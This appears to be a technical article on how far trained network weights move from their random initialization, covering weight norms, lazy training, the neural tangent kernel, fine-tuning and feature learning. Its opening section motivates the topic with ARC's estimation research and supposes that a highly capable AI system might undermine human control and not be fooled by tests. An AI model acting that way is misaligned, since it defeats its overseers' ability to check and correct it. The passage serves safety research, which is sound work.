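# How far trained network weights stay from their random initialization

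## Random starting weights and the ways to measure distance from them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Before training begins, a program sets nearly all of them at random. These random starting values are the network's initialization, or W0 for short. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network does something useful, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. How far training moves the weights from W0, and how much of the original randomness remains at the end, is not simple to measure, mostly because "far" has several reasonable meanings and the resulting measurements can differ by large factors.

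The question matters because much of the theory holds only at initialization, when the weights are independent draws from a known distribution and the standard tools of probability apply. Nobody has a comparable description of trained weights, and the networks that people use or worry about are trained. One research programme in AI safety, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), depends on extending results from random networks to trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates the average output of a random network from its weights alone, and likens the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would carry the method through training, which ARC expects to be much harder. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the aim is to find out such things as whether a highly intelligent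 system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not settle that, because such a system may not be fooled by the tests. Unless training leaves the weights near random in the sense that the method needs, the base case may be of little use for trained networks.

People often confuse three questions about how a trained network relates to its random initialization. The first is whether the weights stay close to their own starting values. The second is whether they resemble a random draw, meaning that they have the statistics of random weights, whether or not they are close to the values the network started with. The third is whether an analysis made for random networks still gives correct answers when applied to the trained one. These questions can have different answers for the same network.

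### Weight matrices and the scale of the random draw

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of layers in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a layer and the one before it each have n neurons, there are n² weights between them. These weights form the weight matrix W, a square table with one row per neuron, and n is called the width. For an input vector x, the layer's sums are the entries of the product Wx. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more complicated layers, but most of their weights are also in matrices that multiply vectors.

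To initialize W, the standard recipe draws each entry independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. That leaves one number to choose, the variance, and it has to shrink as the layer gets wider. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the right value for ReLU networks. A neuron adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, the variances of the products add, so the sum has variance

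n · Var(w) · E[x²].

The inputs x are the ReLU outputs of the previous layer. ReLU discards the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ · n · Var(w), and L layers multiply it by that factor raised to the power L. Unless the factor is 1, the signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. Setting the factor to 1 gives Var(w) = 2/n. A linear network has no factor of ½, so Var(w) = 1/n, which is the older rule known as Xavier initialization. The same reasoning applies to the size of the gradients, which pass backwards through the network.

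These constants affect training, at least in deep networks without the stabilizing techniques developed later. Researchers had previously used a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 whatever the width. For one ten-layer image network of the time, He and colleagues calculated that this choice made the gradient at the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than it would be under their rule. A 30-layer ReLU network learned when its initial weights had variance 2/n but stalled completely with 1/n. At 22 layers both versions learned, though the one with 2/n started improving earlier. The factor of two therefore makes a visible difference only when many layers compound it, while the dependence on 1/n matters at any depth.

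Language models of 2026 still scale the variance as 1/n but use other constants. The baseline recipe in *ArchSpace* (2026) has variance 2/(5d), where d is the model's width, and further divides the standard deviation of the matrices that write each block's output by the square root of the number of blocks. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three language models with standard deviation 0.5/√d, or 0.016, 0.011 and 0.009 at widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072. DeepSeek-V3's value of 0.006 fits the same formula at its width of 7,168. The *ArchSpace* and Trinity recipes both cut off the Gaussian at three standard deviations, which hardly changes it. A few parameters are not random. In *ArchSpace*, for example, the scaling weights in normalization layers start at exactly one. The older constant remains common in theoretical work on random MLPs. *Estimating the expected output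 of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind ARC's base case, draws every weight with variance 2/n.

### What a gradient step adds to the matrix

Training by gradient descent works from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. The algorithm calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a single training example the resulting change to a weight matrix has a very particular form. Let h be the vector coming into the layer, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's sums, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The change is

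ΔW = −η · g · hᵀ,

meaning that the entry in row i and column j changes by −η times gᵢ times hⱼ.

A matrix of this form has rank one. Its output is always a multiple of g, and the multiple depends only on how much the input vector overlaps with h. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) points out that the update acts on only one direction out of n, and that this is the direction of the incoming data. An ordinary training step averages the updates from a batch of examples, so its rank can be as high as the number of examples in the batch, but each of those updates still aligns with an input to the layer. A random matrix has no such alignment. This difference in structure between W0 and the updates is the main reason different measures of distance give such different results.

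### Five measures of change

Write W for the trained matrix and D = W − W0 for the total change. Researchers measure D, or its effects, in at least these ways:

- The Frobenius norm of D is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is ordinary straight-line distance, if one thinks of the n² weights as coordinates of a point. People usually divide it by the Frobenius norm of W0 and quote a percentage.
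- The spectral norm of D is the largest factor by which D can stretch a vector. Any matrix acts by rotating a vector (possibly with a reflection), stretching it by separate factors along perpendicular axes, and rotating it again. The stretch factors are the singular values, the full list of them is the matrix's spectrum, and the spectral norm is the largest.
- The largest entry change is the biggest absolute value anywhere in D.
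- The cosine similarity of W and W0 multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by both Frobenius norms. It is 1 when W is a positive multiple of W0 and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. It ignores overall size.
- The change in the function compares outputs before and after training, for instance as the average distance between the two outputs relative to the size of the original one. It needs a choice of inputs to average over, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice.

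The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so the spectral norm of an n by n matrix lies between the Frobenius norm divided by √n and the Frobenius norm itself. Where it falls in this range depends on how evenly the matrix stretches different directions. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, summarizes this. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and n for a matrix that stretches all directions equally.

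Published figures for "weight change" do not all use the same norm or reference point. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, tracked relative weight change in several image networks and found it generally larger in later layers than in early ones. Their measure sums absolute changes instead of squared ones, and it compares the weights at each step with those at the step before. It therefore measures how fast the weights move, and distance from initialization cannot be inferred from it. A layer that oscillated around W0 would score high while staying close to it, and a layer that drifted slowly and steadily could score low and still end far away.

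### A worked example at width 4,096

If n = 4,096 and the entries of W0 are drawn with standard deviation 1/√n = 1/64, their average square is about 1/4,096. W0 has 4,096² entries, so their squares sum to about 4,096 and the Frobenius norm is about 64. The spectral norm requires a result from random matrix theory that Yang and colleagues use throughout. For independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the spectral norm is close to σ times the sum of the square roots of the two dimensions, which here is (64 + 64)/64 = 2. W0 stretches a typical vector by a factor of about 1 and the vector it stretches most by a factor of about 2.

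Suppose a rank-one change D with spectral norm 2 is added to W0. Its Frobenius norm is also 2, because a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. That is 2/64, or about 3%, of the Frobenius norm of W0. The cosine between the old matrix and the new one is about 1/√(1 + 4/4,096), or 0.9995. If D spreads evenly over the matrix, each entry moves by about 0.0005, against a standard deviation of 0.016. The matrix has barely moved by these three measures, but in spectral norm the change is as large as W0 itself.

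Which description fits depends on the layer's input. Take an input vector of length 64 whose components have a typical size of 1. If its direction is random, W0 turns it into an output of length about 64 and D adds a vector of length about 2. This is a correction of only 3%, so the output gives little sign that the layer has changed much. If the input points exactly along the direction that D responds to, W0 still contributes about 64, but D contributes 128. The change then makes up most of the output, whose length rises to about 143.

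A Frobenius norm of 2 is compatible with quite different changes, as the following comparison for the same width shows. The values are approximate.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0, standard deviation 1/64 | 64 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Rank-one change, evenly spread | 2 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| One single weight changed by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent Gaussian noise on every weight | 2 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
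| Random change with all singular values equal | 2 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

All four changes leave the cosine with W0 at about 0.9995. The noise changes every output by roughly 3%, and no input of the given length can raise that much above 6%. Changing one weight by 2 moves that entry by 128 standard deviations, which greatly affects one neuron and has no effect on the others in its layer. The Frobenius distance alone cannot distinguish these cases.

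The rank-one case matters most because gradient steps resemble it. Yang and colleagues computed gradient updates for MLPs of width 300 on small colour photographs, and the stable rank of an update stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches. They also extend their argument to Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales the gradient entry by entry. But Muon, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* names as the optimizer for the hidden layers of its models, reshapes each update so that its singular values are nearly equal. A Muon step is therefore closer to the last row of the table, and it has to move much further in Frobenius norm to reach a given spectral norm. Even when each step is close to rank one, the sum of thousands of steps need not be low-rank, because the steps can point in different directions.

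The gap between the spectral and Frobenius measures grows with width. A rank-one change with the same spectral norm as W0 produces a relative Frobenius change of 2/√n, which is 12.5% at width 256, 3% at width 4,096, and approaches zero as n grows. Yang and colleagues note that an update that matches the initial matrix in spectral norm has entries √n times smaller than the initial ones. They therefore hold that the common claim that weights in very wide networks do not move is true in some metrics and false in others.

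Relative distance depends as much on the starting scale as on the size of the change. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, treat the starting scale as a setting to tune, with standard deviation n^(−γ) for a matrix of width n. The usual scale is γ = 1/2. At γ = 1, the entries of a 4,096-wide matrix start with standard deviation 1/4,096, the Frobenius norm of W0 falls from 64 to 1, and the spectral norm falls from 2 to 1/32. The same rank-one change of norm 2 is then 200% of the starting Frobenius norm, up from about 3% at the usual scale, and the cosine between the starting and changed matrices is about 0.45, so the matrix is no longer close to its initialization by either measure.

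Hang and colleagues found that γ = 1 gave a lower validation loss than γ = 1/2, by 0.05 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters but only 0.003 for one with 1.5 billion. They traced the shrinking gain to a small constant in the normalization layers that outweighs very small signals, and to attention's tendency to concentrate on the first token. After they reduced the constant and added a gate to the attention output, the advantage persisted at the larger size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 22.5 to 25.0. Starting scales even smaller than that of γ = 1 gave worse results. At γ = 1, the stable rank of the first-layer matrices they tracked dropped steeply early in training and then climbed, while at γ = 1/2 it began high and declined slowly. These models are small by current standards, and the recipes in *ArchSpace* and the Trinity report use the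 usual scale. Still, if small initialization became the default, as Hang and colleagues recommend, trained networks would probably keep a smaller share of their starting values simply because those values would be smaller.

### Keeping the starting values and looking random

A matrix can be far from its starting point W0 and still look like a random draw, or be close to W0 and not look like one. Multiplying W0 on the left and on the right by two random rotations produces the first case. Rotations do not stretch anything, so every singular value stays the same. If the entries of W0 are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the entries of the rotated matrix are too, so no statistical test could distinguish it from an initialization. At width 4,096, however, the cosine between the rotated matrix and W0 is typically around 0.0002, and the Frobenius distance is about 90, as for two unrelated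 draws.

The rank-one example shows the reverse case, in which a matrix stays close to its starting weights but is recognizably no longer a random draw. The changed matrix has a cosine of 0.9995 with its starting point, but random matrix theory puts its largest singular value at about 2.5, compared with about 2 for a purely random matrix of the same size and variance.

Something close to the rotation case also happens in training. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) measures the difference between initial and final weights in several norms, and in some of its training set-ups the spectrum stayed essentially the same even though the weights had moved. An unchanged spectrum is therefore weak evidence that the weights stayed near their initial values.

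A trained network can depend on its particular starting values, not just on the distribution they came from. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image networks to completion and then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, without retraining. They used either the layer's own initial values or a fresh random draw from the same distribution. In an MLP with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, every layer except the first could be reset to its own initial values with little harm. A fresh draw in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Both replacements are equally random, so the difference has to come from the other layers having adapted to those specific initial values.

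In residual networks, however, where a shortcut carries the signal around each block, many blocks also tolerated a fresh random draw, probably because the shortcut dominates there. Restoring all the tolerant layers to their initial weights at once did not work well, although for one deep residual network Zhang and colleagues found a grouping that let them restore about half of the layers together. For the digit network, they also measured how far each layer had moved from its initial weights, using Euclidean distance and the largest change in any single weight. Neither measure had any obvious relation to whether the layer could be restored, so distance in weight space was a poor guide to the effect on the network's function.

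Answering the first two questions does not settle the third, whether a random-network analysis still works. Such analyses commonly treat a layer's input as unrelated to its weights. In the rank-one example, this would mean that every input of length 64 gives an output of length 64. That prediction is typically off by only about 1% for a random input, but it is too low by more than half for the aligned one. Gradient steps line up with the inputs a layer receives, so a trained layer should be expected to get aligned inputs. The analysis can therefore fail badly even when the matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.9995 with its starting weights.

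Weights can also move far from W0 and still resemble a random draw. The estimator from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes a particular network's current weights as input, and it would do as well on the rotated W0 as on the original, because the rotated matrix is just another random draw. Such a method requires the weights to resemble a random draw, but not to be close to W0. Other results do require the weights to be close to W0, especially those that replace the network with its linear approximation around W0. ARC attributes the difficulty for its own method to the structure that training adds, where specific departures from Gaussian behaviour that were negligible at the start can become much more important.

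### Reordered neurons

Raw distance between two networks also depends on the order of the neurons in their hidden layers, which is arbitrary, and this effect can be as large as any described so far. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives a short proof that reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network computes. If P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then replacing a layer's matrix W1 with P·W1 puts the same neurons in a new order. Replacing the next matrix W2 with W2·Pᵀ undoes the reordering. ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering before it gives the same result as reordering after it. The two permutations therefore cancel, and the output is the same for every input.

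The d neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered in d! ways without changing a network's function, and the network's total is the product of these counts over its hidden layers. For a single layer of 4,096 neurons, the count has 13,020 digits. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes similar symmetries for the channels of convolutional networks and the attention heads of transformers. ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. For example, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it does not change the function.

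In the running example, randomly reordering the rows of W0 gives a matrix at Frobenius distance about 90 from W0, with a cosine near zero. A permutation is a special kind of rotation (allowing for reflections), so it also preserves the spectrum. Unlike a general rotation, it can pass through ReLU without changing the network's function, provided the columns of the next matrix are reordered to match. This change at distance 90 then has no effect on the function, whereas the earlier change at distance 2 could dominate the layer's output. Two networks trained from different random seeds may therefore have learned nearly the same function and still be as far apart as two unrelated draws.

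The remedy is to match neurons before comparing the networks. One common version, weight matching, looks for the permutation of one network that brings it closest to the other in Euclidean distance. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses this method. A variant matches neurons by how they respond to data. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) first normalizes both networks to remove the rescaling symmetry and then aligns them. None of these procedures is sure to find the smallest distance. Solving the problem exactly over all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the usual algorithms solve it one layer at a time, which introduces errors. When Crisostomi used a standard method to map network A onto B, B onto C and C back onto A, the final weights differed from the original A and were clearly less well connected to it. Matching also creates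 a little overlap between unrelated weights. Choosing the best pairing between the rows of two unrelated 4,096-wide random matrices raises their cosine from about zero to roughly 0.05, so a matched similarity is meaningful only if it exceeds that baseline.

The problem is milder when measuring the distance between a network and its own initialization. Training changes the weights in small steps, so each neuron at the end can be matched with the same neuron at the start, and the raw distance between their weights is a meaningful measure of how far the weights moved in that run. It is still an upper bound on how different the network has become, since some of the movement may have been in directions that leave the network's function unchanged.

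## Lazy training: when the weights barely move

Some networks fit their training data while every weight stays very close to its starting value. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). A mathematical description of such a network at its random starting point stays valid until training ends, so theorists can calculate the whole course of training in advance. This is the most favourable case for applying an analysis of random networks to trained ones. Most useful networks do not seem to train this way, although fine-tuning pretrained models may be a partial exception.

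### The linear approximation and its kernel

Let W stand for all the weights of a network in one long list, W0 for their starting values, and f(x; W) for the output on an input x, which for simplicity is a single number. If the weights change only a little, then

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W0) + ∇f(x; W0) · (W − W0).

The gradient ∇f(x; W0) gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight at initialization. The right-hand side is the linearized model, which is linear in the weights but not in x, because the gradient depends nonlinearly on x. Any smooth network follows its linearized model for the first few training steps. Chizat and colleagues define lazy training as the less expected case in which the two follow nearly the same path until training stops.

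Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this kind of training through a function of two inputs,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; W) · ∇f(x′; W).

This neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much training on one example changes the output on another. If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step with a small learning rate η on an example x′ with target y′ changes the output at x by about −η · (f(x′) − y′) · Θ(x, x′).

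The kernel normally depends on the current weights, so it varies between random initializations and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel comes to depend only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, and stays constant throughout training. Their proof that it stays constant assumes a smooth nonlinear function, which rules out ReLU, but they did not think the result needs this assumption.

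### How a wide network learns with tiny weight changes

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows how this is possible. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ aᵢ · φ(bᵢ · x),

where φ is the nonlinear function, and the weights aᵢ and the sums bᵢ · x have a typical size of 1 at the start. Each of the n terms is then about 1/√n in size. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and the output is also about 1.

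Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is φ(bᵢ · x)/√n. If every aᵢ moves by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, each neuron adds about 1/n to the output. These contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to about 1. Each weight has moved by about 1/√n of its own size, which is 1.6% at a width of 4,096 and 0.1% at a width of one million. Together, these small changes affect the output as much as the initial random terms, which are individually much larger but mostly cancel.

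The linear approximation also stays accurate. For example, the output's derivative with respect to bᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, which has changed by only about 1/√n. The kernel averages such terms over all neurons, so it hardly changes either.

In deeper networks, the matrices between hidden layers move even less. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, calculated that each entry of such a matrix moves by about 1/n of its initial size, because the change is spread over n² entries. For the 4,096-wide matrix with a starting Frobenius norm of 64, the total change has a Frobenius norm of very roughly 1/64. The spectral norm of the change can be no larger than that, while the initial matrix has a spectral norm of 2. Lazy training therefore keeps the weights near W0 in both norms, whereas in feature learning the spectral norm of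 the change remains comparable to that of the initial matrix.

### The lazy criterion and the scale of the output

Width is only one route to laziness. Chizat and colleagues compared how much a gradient step reduces the loss with how much it changes the network's gradient. For squared error, they found that training is lazy if

κ = ‖f(W0) − y‖ · ‖D²f(W0)‖ / ‖Df(W0)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f(W0) is the list of initial outputs on the training data, y is the list of targets, Df is the matrix of first derivatives with respect to the weights, and D²f holds the second derivatives. Roughly speaking, the weights have to travel a distance equal to the initial error divided by the slope. Over that distance the slope changes by the curvature times the distance, and κ is this change as a fraction of the slope. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

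Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies both the slope and the curvature by α. Because κ has the square of the slope in its denominator, it falls as 1/α, provided the initial error stays bounded. Researchers usually ensure this by subtracting the initial output, so the trained model is α · [f(x; W) − f(x; W0)].

A network with a single hidden neuron shows the effect. Let f = a · ReLU(b · x), start with a = b = 1, and train on one example with x = 1 and target 1. Training has to bring the scaled change in output, α · (ab − 1), to 1. By symmetry a and b stay equal, so both end at √(1 + 1/α). In the linearized model, both would end at 1 + 1/(2α). The last column below gives the real network's output error when it uses the linearized model's weights.

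| Output scale α | κ | Change in each weight | Error from linearizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 41% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

This network has width one and is lazy at α = 100. Chizat and colleagues proved more generally that if the initial output is zero, then over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α and differ from the linearized model's weights by order 1/α².

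The same criterion explains the effect of width. If the output is a sum over n neurons multiplied by 1/√n, as in the example above, κ falls as the network gets wider. If the factor is 1/n, κ need not fall, and the neurons can still move substantially in the limit of infinite width. Chizat and colleagues therefore attributed laziness to an often implicit choice of scale rather than to the number of parameters itself. Larger initial weights have an effect similar to a larger output scale. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the initial weights is equivalent to multiplying the output scale by four.

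### Training as kernel regression

With a constant kernel, training becomes a problem that has had a known solution for a long time. Let X be the training inputs, Y their targets and f₀ the initial network. Under squared error, each independent component of the training error shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel matrix Θ(X, X) and t is the training time. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the network ends at

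f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · (Y − f₀(X)).

This is kernel regression, and everything on the right-hand side is known before training starts. Training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In the infinite-width limit, the random draw of the initial weights affects the result only through f₀.

An analysis at initialization therefore still holds at the end of training, but only if the learned term is added. That term is as large as the output, even though no single weight has changed noticeably. A method that treated the final weights as another random draw would miss everything the network had learned.

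The drawback of lazy training is that the kernel cannot adapt to the data. The network learns to combine a fixed set of features, the entries of its initial gradient, and develops no new ones. Networks are much harder to analyze outside this regime. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) described the analysis of deep networks there as generally intractable, with most results limited to two layers.

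### Early evidence on whether useful networks are lazy

Chizat and colleagues tested lazy training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They raised the output scale of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off as the network approached its linearized version. They also trained wider networks. A wide ResNet reached 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7% when linearized, and a wide VGG-11 reached 89.7% and 61.7%. An older method with fixed random features had achieved 84.2%.

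These gaps probably overstate how much a fixed kernel reduces accuracy. The linearized networks fitted only 55% and 61% of their training data. Chizat and colleagues traced this to a badly conditioned optimization problem, in which some of the kernel's eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding errors hardly shrink. They noted that another group had obtained 77.4% with a specially designed linearized network, which is much better but still well below ordinary training. They accepted that sufficiently wide networks with standard initialization become lazy, but argued that the ones that perform well are far from that limit.

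Geiger and colleagues mapped the boundary between the regimes by varying the output scale α over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths n. They used the 1/√n factor in the last layer and subtracted the initial output. Test error and the relative change in the kernel depended mainly on the product α√n, so the boundary lies at an output scale proportional to 1/√n. As the network gets wider, training eventually becomes lazy if α stays fixed, but not if α shrinks as 1/√n.

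Their results on performance were more mixed than those of Chizat and colleagues. With 10,000 training images in two classes, fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, whether the images were handwritten digits, handwritten letters, clothing or CIFAR-10. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, but neither regime had a clear advantage on clothing images. Lazy training therefore doesn't always hurt performance, at least for small datasets and architectures that suit images poorly.

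Geiger and colleagues also cited learning curves from a companion study of a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Test error fell as the number of training examples to the power −1/3 in the lazy regime and −1/2 with feature learning. A hundred times more data would then cut the error by a factor of about 4.6 in the lazy regime and 10 with feature learning. These exponents may not hold for other tasks, but an advantage that grows with the amount of data would matter a great deal for models trained on very large datasets.

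They also used the kernel from the end of training for kernel regression, and it had essentially the same test error as the trained network. The final kernel therefore contained the learned features. Because that kernel is not available at initialization, an analysis of the random network would miss them.

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) imprinted the letter "a" on the matrix between two hidden layers by setting the initial weights outside the letter's shape to zero. They then trained the network on images of handwritten symbols from 369 classes. With 512 neurons per hidden layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data, and the imprint did not harm training. With 256 neurons, the letter faded as training became unstable and the loss rose sharply. The threshold between these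 two outcomes was about 300 neurons. On all three datasets tested, wider networks ended closer to their starting weights.

Jesus and colleagues suggested that stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small batches of examples, can find good solutions only near the starting point. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a visible letter shows only that individual entries have changed little compared with their initial size. At width 512, an evenly spread rank-one change as large as W0 in spectral norm would move each entry by only about 9% of a typical initial weight. The letter would still be visible after such a change, so its survival does not show that the network was lazy. The narrower networks lost the letter when training broke down, which is little evidence about networks that learn successfully while their weights move far. The experiment also used plain stochastic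 gradient descent, without the weight decay that gradually shrinks initial values in many current models.

These experiments used small networks and date from 2018 to 2020. Later work on finite networks has found that the kernel usually changes, and in a useful way. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reviews studies in which the kernel aligned with directions relevant to the task, and one in which it changed early in training but little afterward. A linear approximation might therefore describe late training fairly well if it is taken around partly trained weights instead of W0. According to the same review, the transition between the two kinds of training is less explored, and its effect on state-of-the-art models is unclear.

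### Whether fine-tuning is close to linear

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower task. It provides the strongest evidence that something like lazy training happens in useful models. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so this evidence is only about closeness to those weights. Even perfectly linear fine-tuning would not show that pretraining had stayed near the random initialization.

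Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect linearity. If a very wide pretrained model can already almost solve a task when given a suitable prompt, fine-tuning needs only small weight changes. They proved that such fine-tuning becomes lazy as width goes to infinity, under assumptions about the architecture and about how closely the task matches pretraining. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights in sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders.

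Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They tested whether the linearized model captured the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed both tests. In sentiment classification of film reviews with 16 examples per class, kernel regression reached 88.3% and ordinary fine-tuning 89.0%. But in classifying questions by type, kernel regression reached only 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suspected that this gap was due to the task's prompt, which was just a colon. On some other tasks, the gap was at most 3 percentage points with a prompt but as much as 16 without one.

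The tests were fairly lenient. A task passed the linearity test if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. It passed the other test if the average relative change in the kernel was below 2, so the kernel could change by more than its own size. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urged readers to look at the underlying numbers. Few-shot classification with a small model also differs greatly from the extensive further training that current language models receive.

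*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence from a larger model. When Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the mean weight drift was below 0.011 in every group of parameters. They used this to justify a kernel analysis, which predicted that training through a small share of the positions in a text would be enough. In nearly all their experiments, this matched or beat training through every position. These results suggest that the kernel analysis is useful, though Kowsher and Chen present it as a tool for prediction, not an exact description of fine-tuning. The small average drift is weaker evidence because the weights could still change a lot along the directions of the inputs.

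In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured both how far the weights moved and the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains only a low-rank addition to the pretrained matrices, and added a penalty that pulled the trainable weights back towards their starting values. In one sentiment task, a fairly strong penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The output gap fell much less, from 2.79 to 2.30. A very weak penalty also reduced the distance but increased the gap to 3.40. So the penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to linear without much loss of accuracy, but distance from the pretrained weights is a poor measure of how linear it is. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues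 also note that linearization does not always appear in ordinary fine-tuning.

A linear model may still be able to do the task even when ordinary fine-tuning is not linear. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports that image models fine-tuned in linearized form performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuned ones in most cases. They were linearized to make separately learned weight changes easier to add and subtract. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) confirms that linearized models have advantages for this purpose, but adds that linearization limits what the model can express and can reduce performance on individual tasks. Linearization also doubles the compute needed to train and run the model.

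Some researchers use the kernel without assuming that it stays constant. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) studies reinforcement learning after pretraining using the kernel of the finite network, which depends on the network's current parameters. This kernel can describe the effect of the next small step, but calculating the final model from it also requires knowing how the kernel will change.

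*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can do more than reweight existing features. In the case it constructs, fine-tuning learns a feature that the pretrained network lacks and preserves the useful ones already there. The same network would not have learned that feature from a random start. A fixed kernel cannot describe this kind of learning, whether computed at the random initialization or from the pretrained weights.

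## Feature learning: small in one norm, large in another

A network in the feature-learning regime (often called the rich regime) changes how its hidden layers respond to the data, unlike a lazy network. In a wide network, this requires a large change to the weights in spectral norm, but the same change can be tiny in Frobenius norm.

Yang and colleagues define feature learning by how a hidden layer's values scale with its width n. Let h be the vector of the layer's n sums for some input. They require both h and its change after a gradient step to have length √n, up to a factor that does not depend on n, so the entries of each have a typical size of about 1. If the length of the change grew faster than √n, its typical entry would grow without bound as the network widened, and if it grew more slowly, the typical entry would shrink toward zero.

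This definition concerns the layer's activity, so weight movement alone does not satisfy it. If a weight matrix changed greatly, but only in a direction that no input has, the features would stay the same. The definition also does not require the new features to be useful or interpretable. Yang and colleagues argue only that any reasonable notion of feature learning needs at least this much change.

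### The spectral condition

Take a weight matrix W with n_in inputs (the fan-in) and n_out outputs (the fan-out). It receives a vector h of length about √n_in and should produce one of length about √n_out. The output can be no longer than the spectral norm of W times the length of h, so the spectral norm must be at least about √(n_out/n_in). For a random matrix whose fan-out is no smaller than its fan-in, a spectral norm of about this size is also enough, because the matrix stretches a typical vector by a factor comparable to its spectral norm. At width 4,096, for example, the typical stretch was about 1 and the spectral norm was about 2.

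The update follows a similar argument. Applied to the same h, the single-example update ΔW = −η · g · hᵀ gives

ΔW · h = −η · g · ‖h‖²,

whose length is η · ‖g‖ · ‖h‖². The spectral norm of ΔW is η · ‖g‖ · ‖h‖, so the update stretches h by exactly its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. To change the output by about √n_out, the update therefore also needs a spectral norm of about √(n_out/n_in). Changes arriving from earlier layers add further terms, but these are no larger in order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues assume that the terms do not cancel exactly.

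The spectral condition is the result:

‖W0‖ ≈ √(n_out/n_in) and ‖ΔW‖ ≈ √(n_out/n_in), both in spectral norm.

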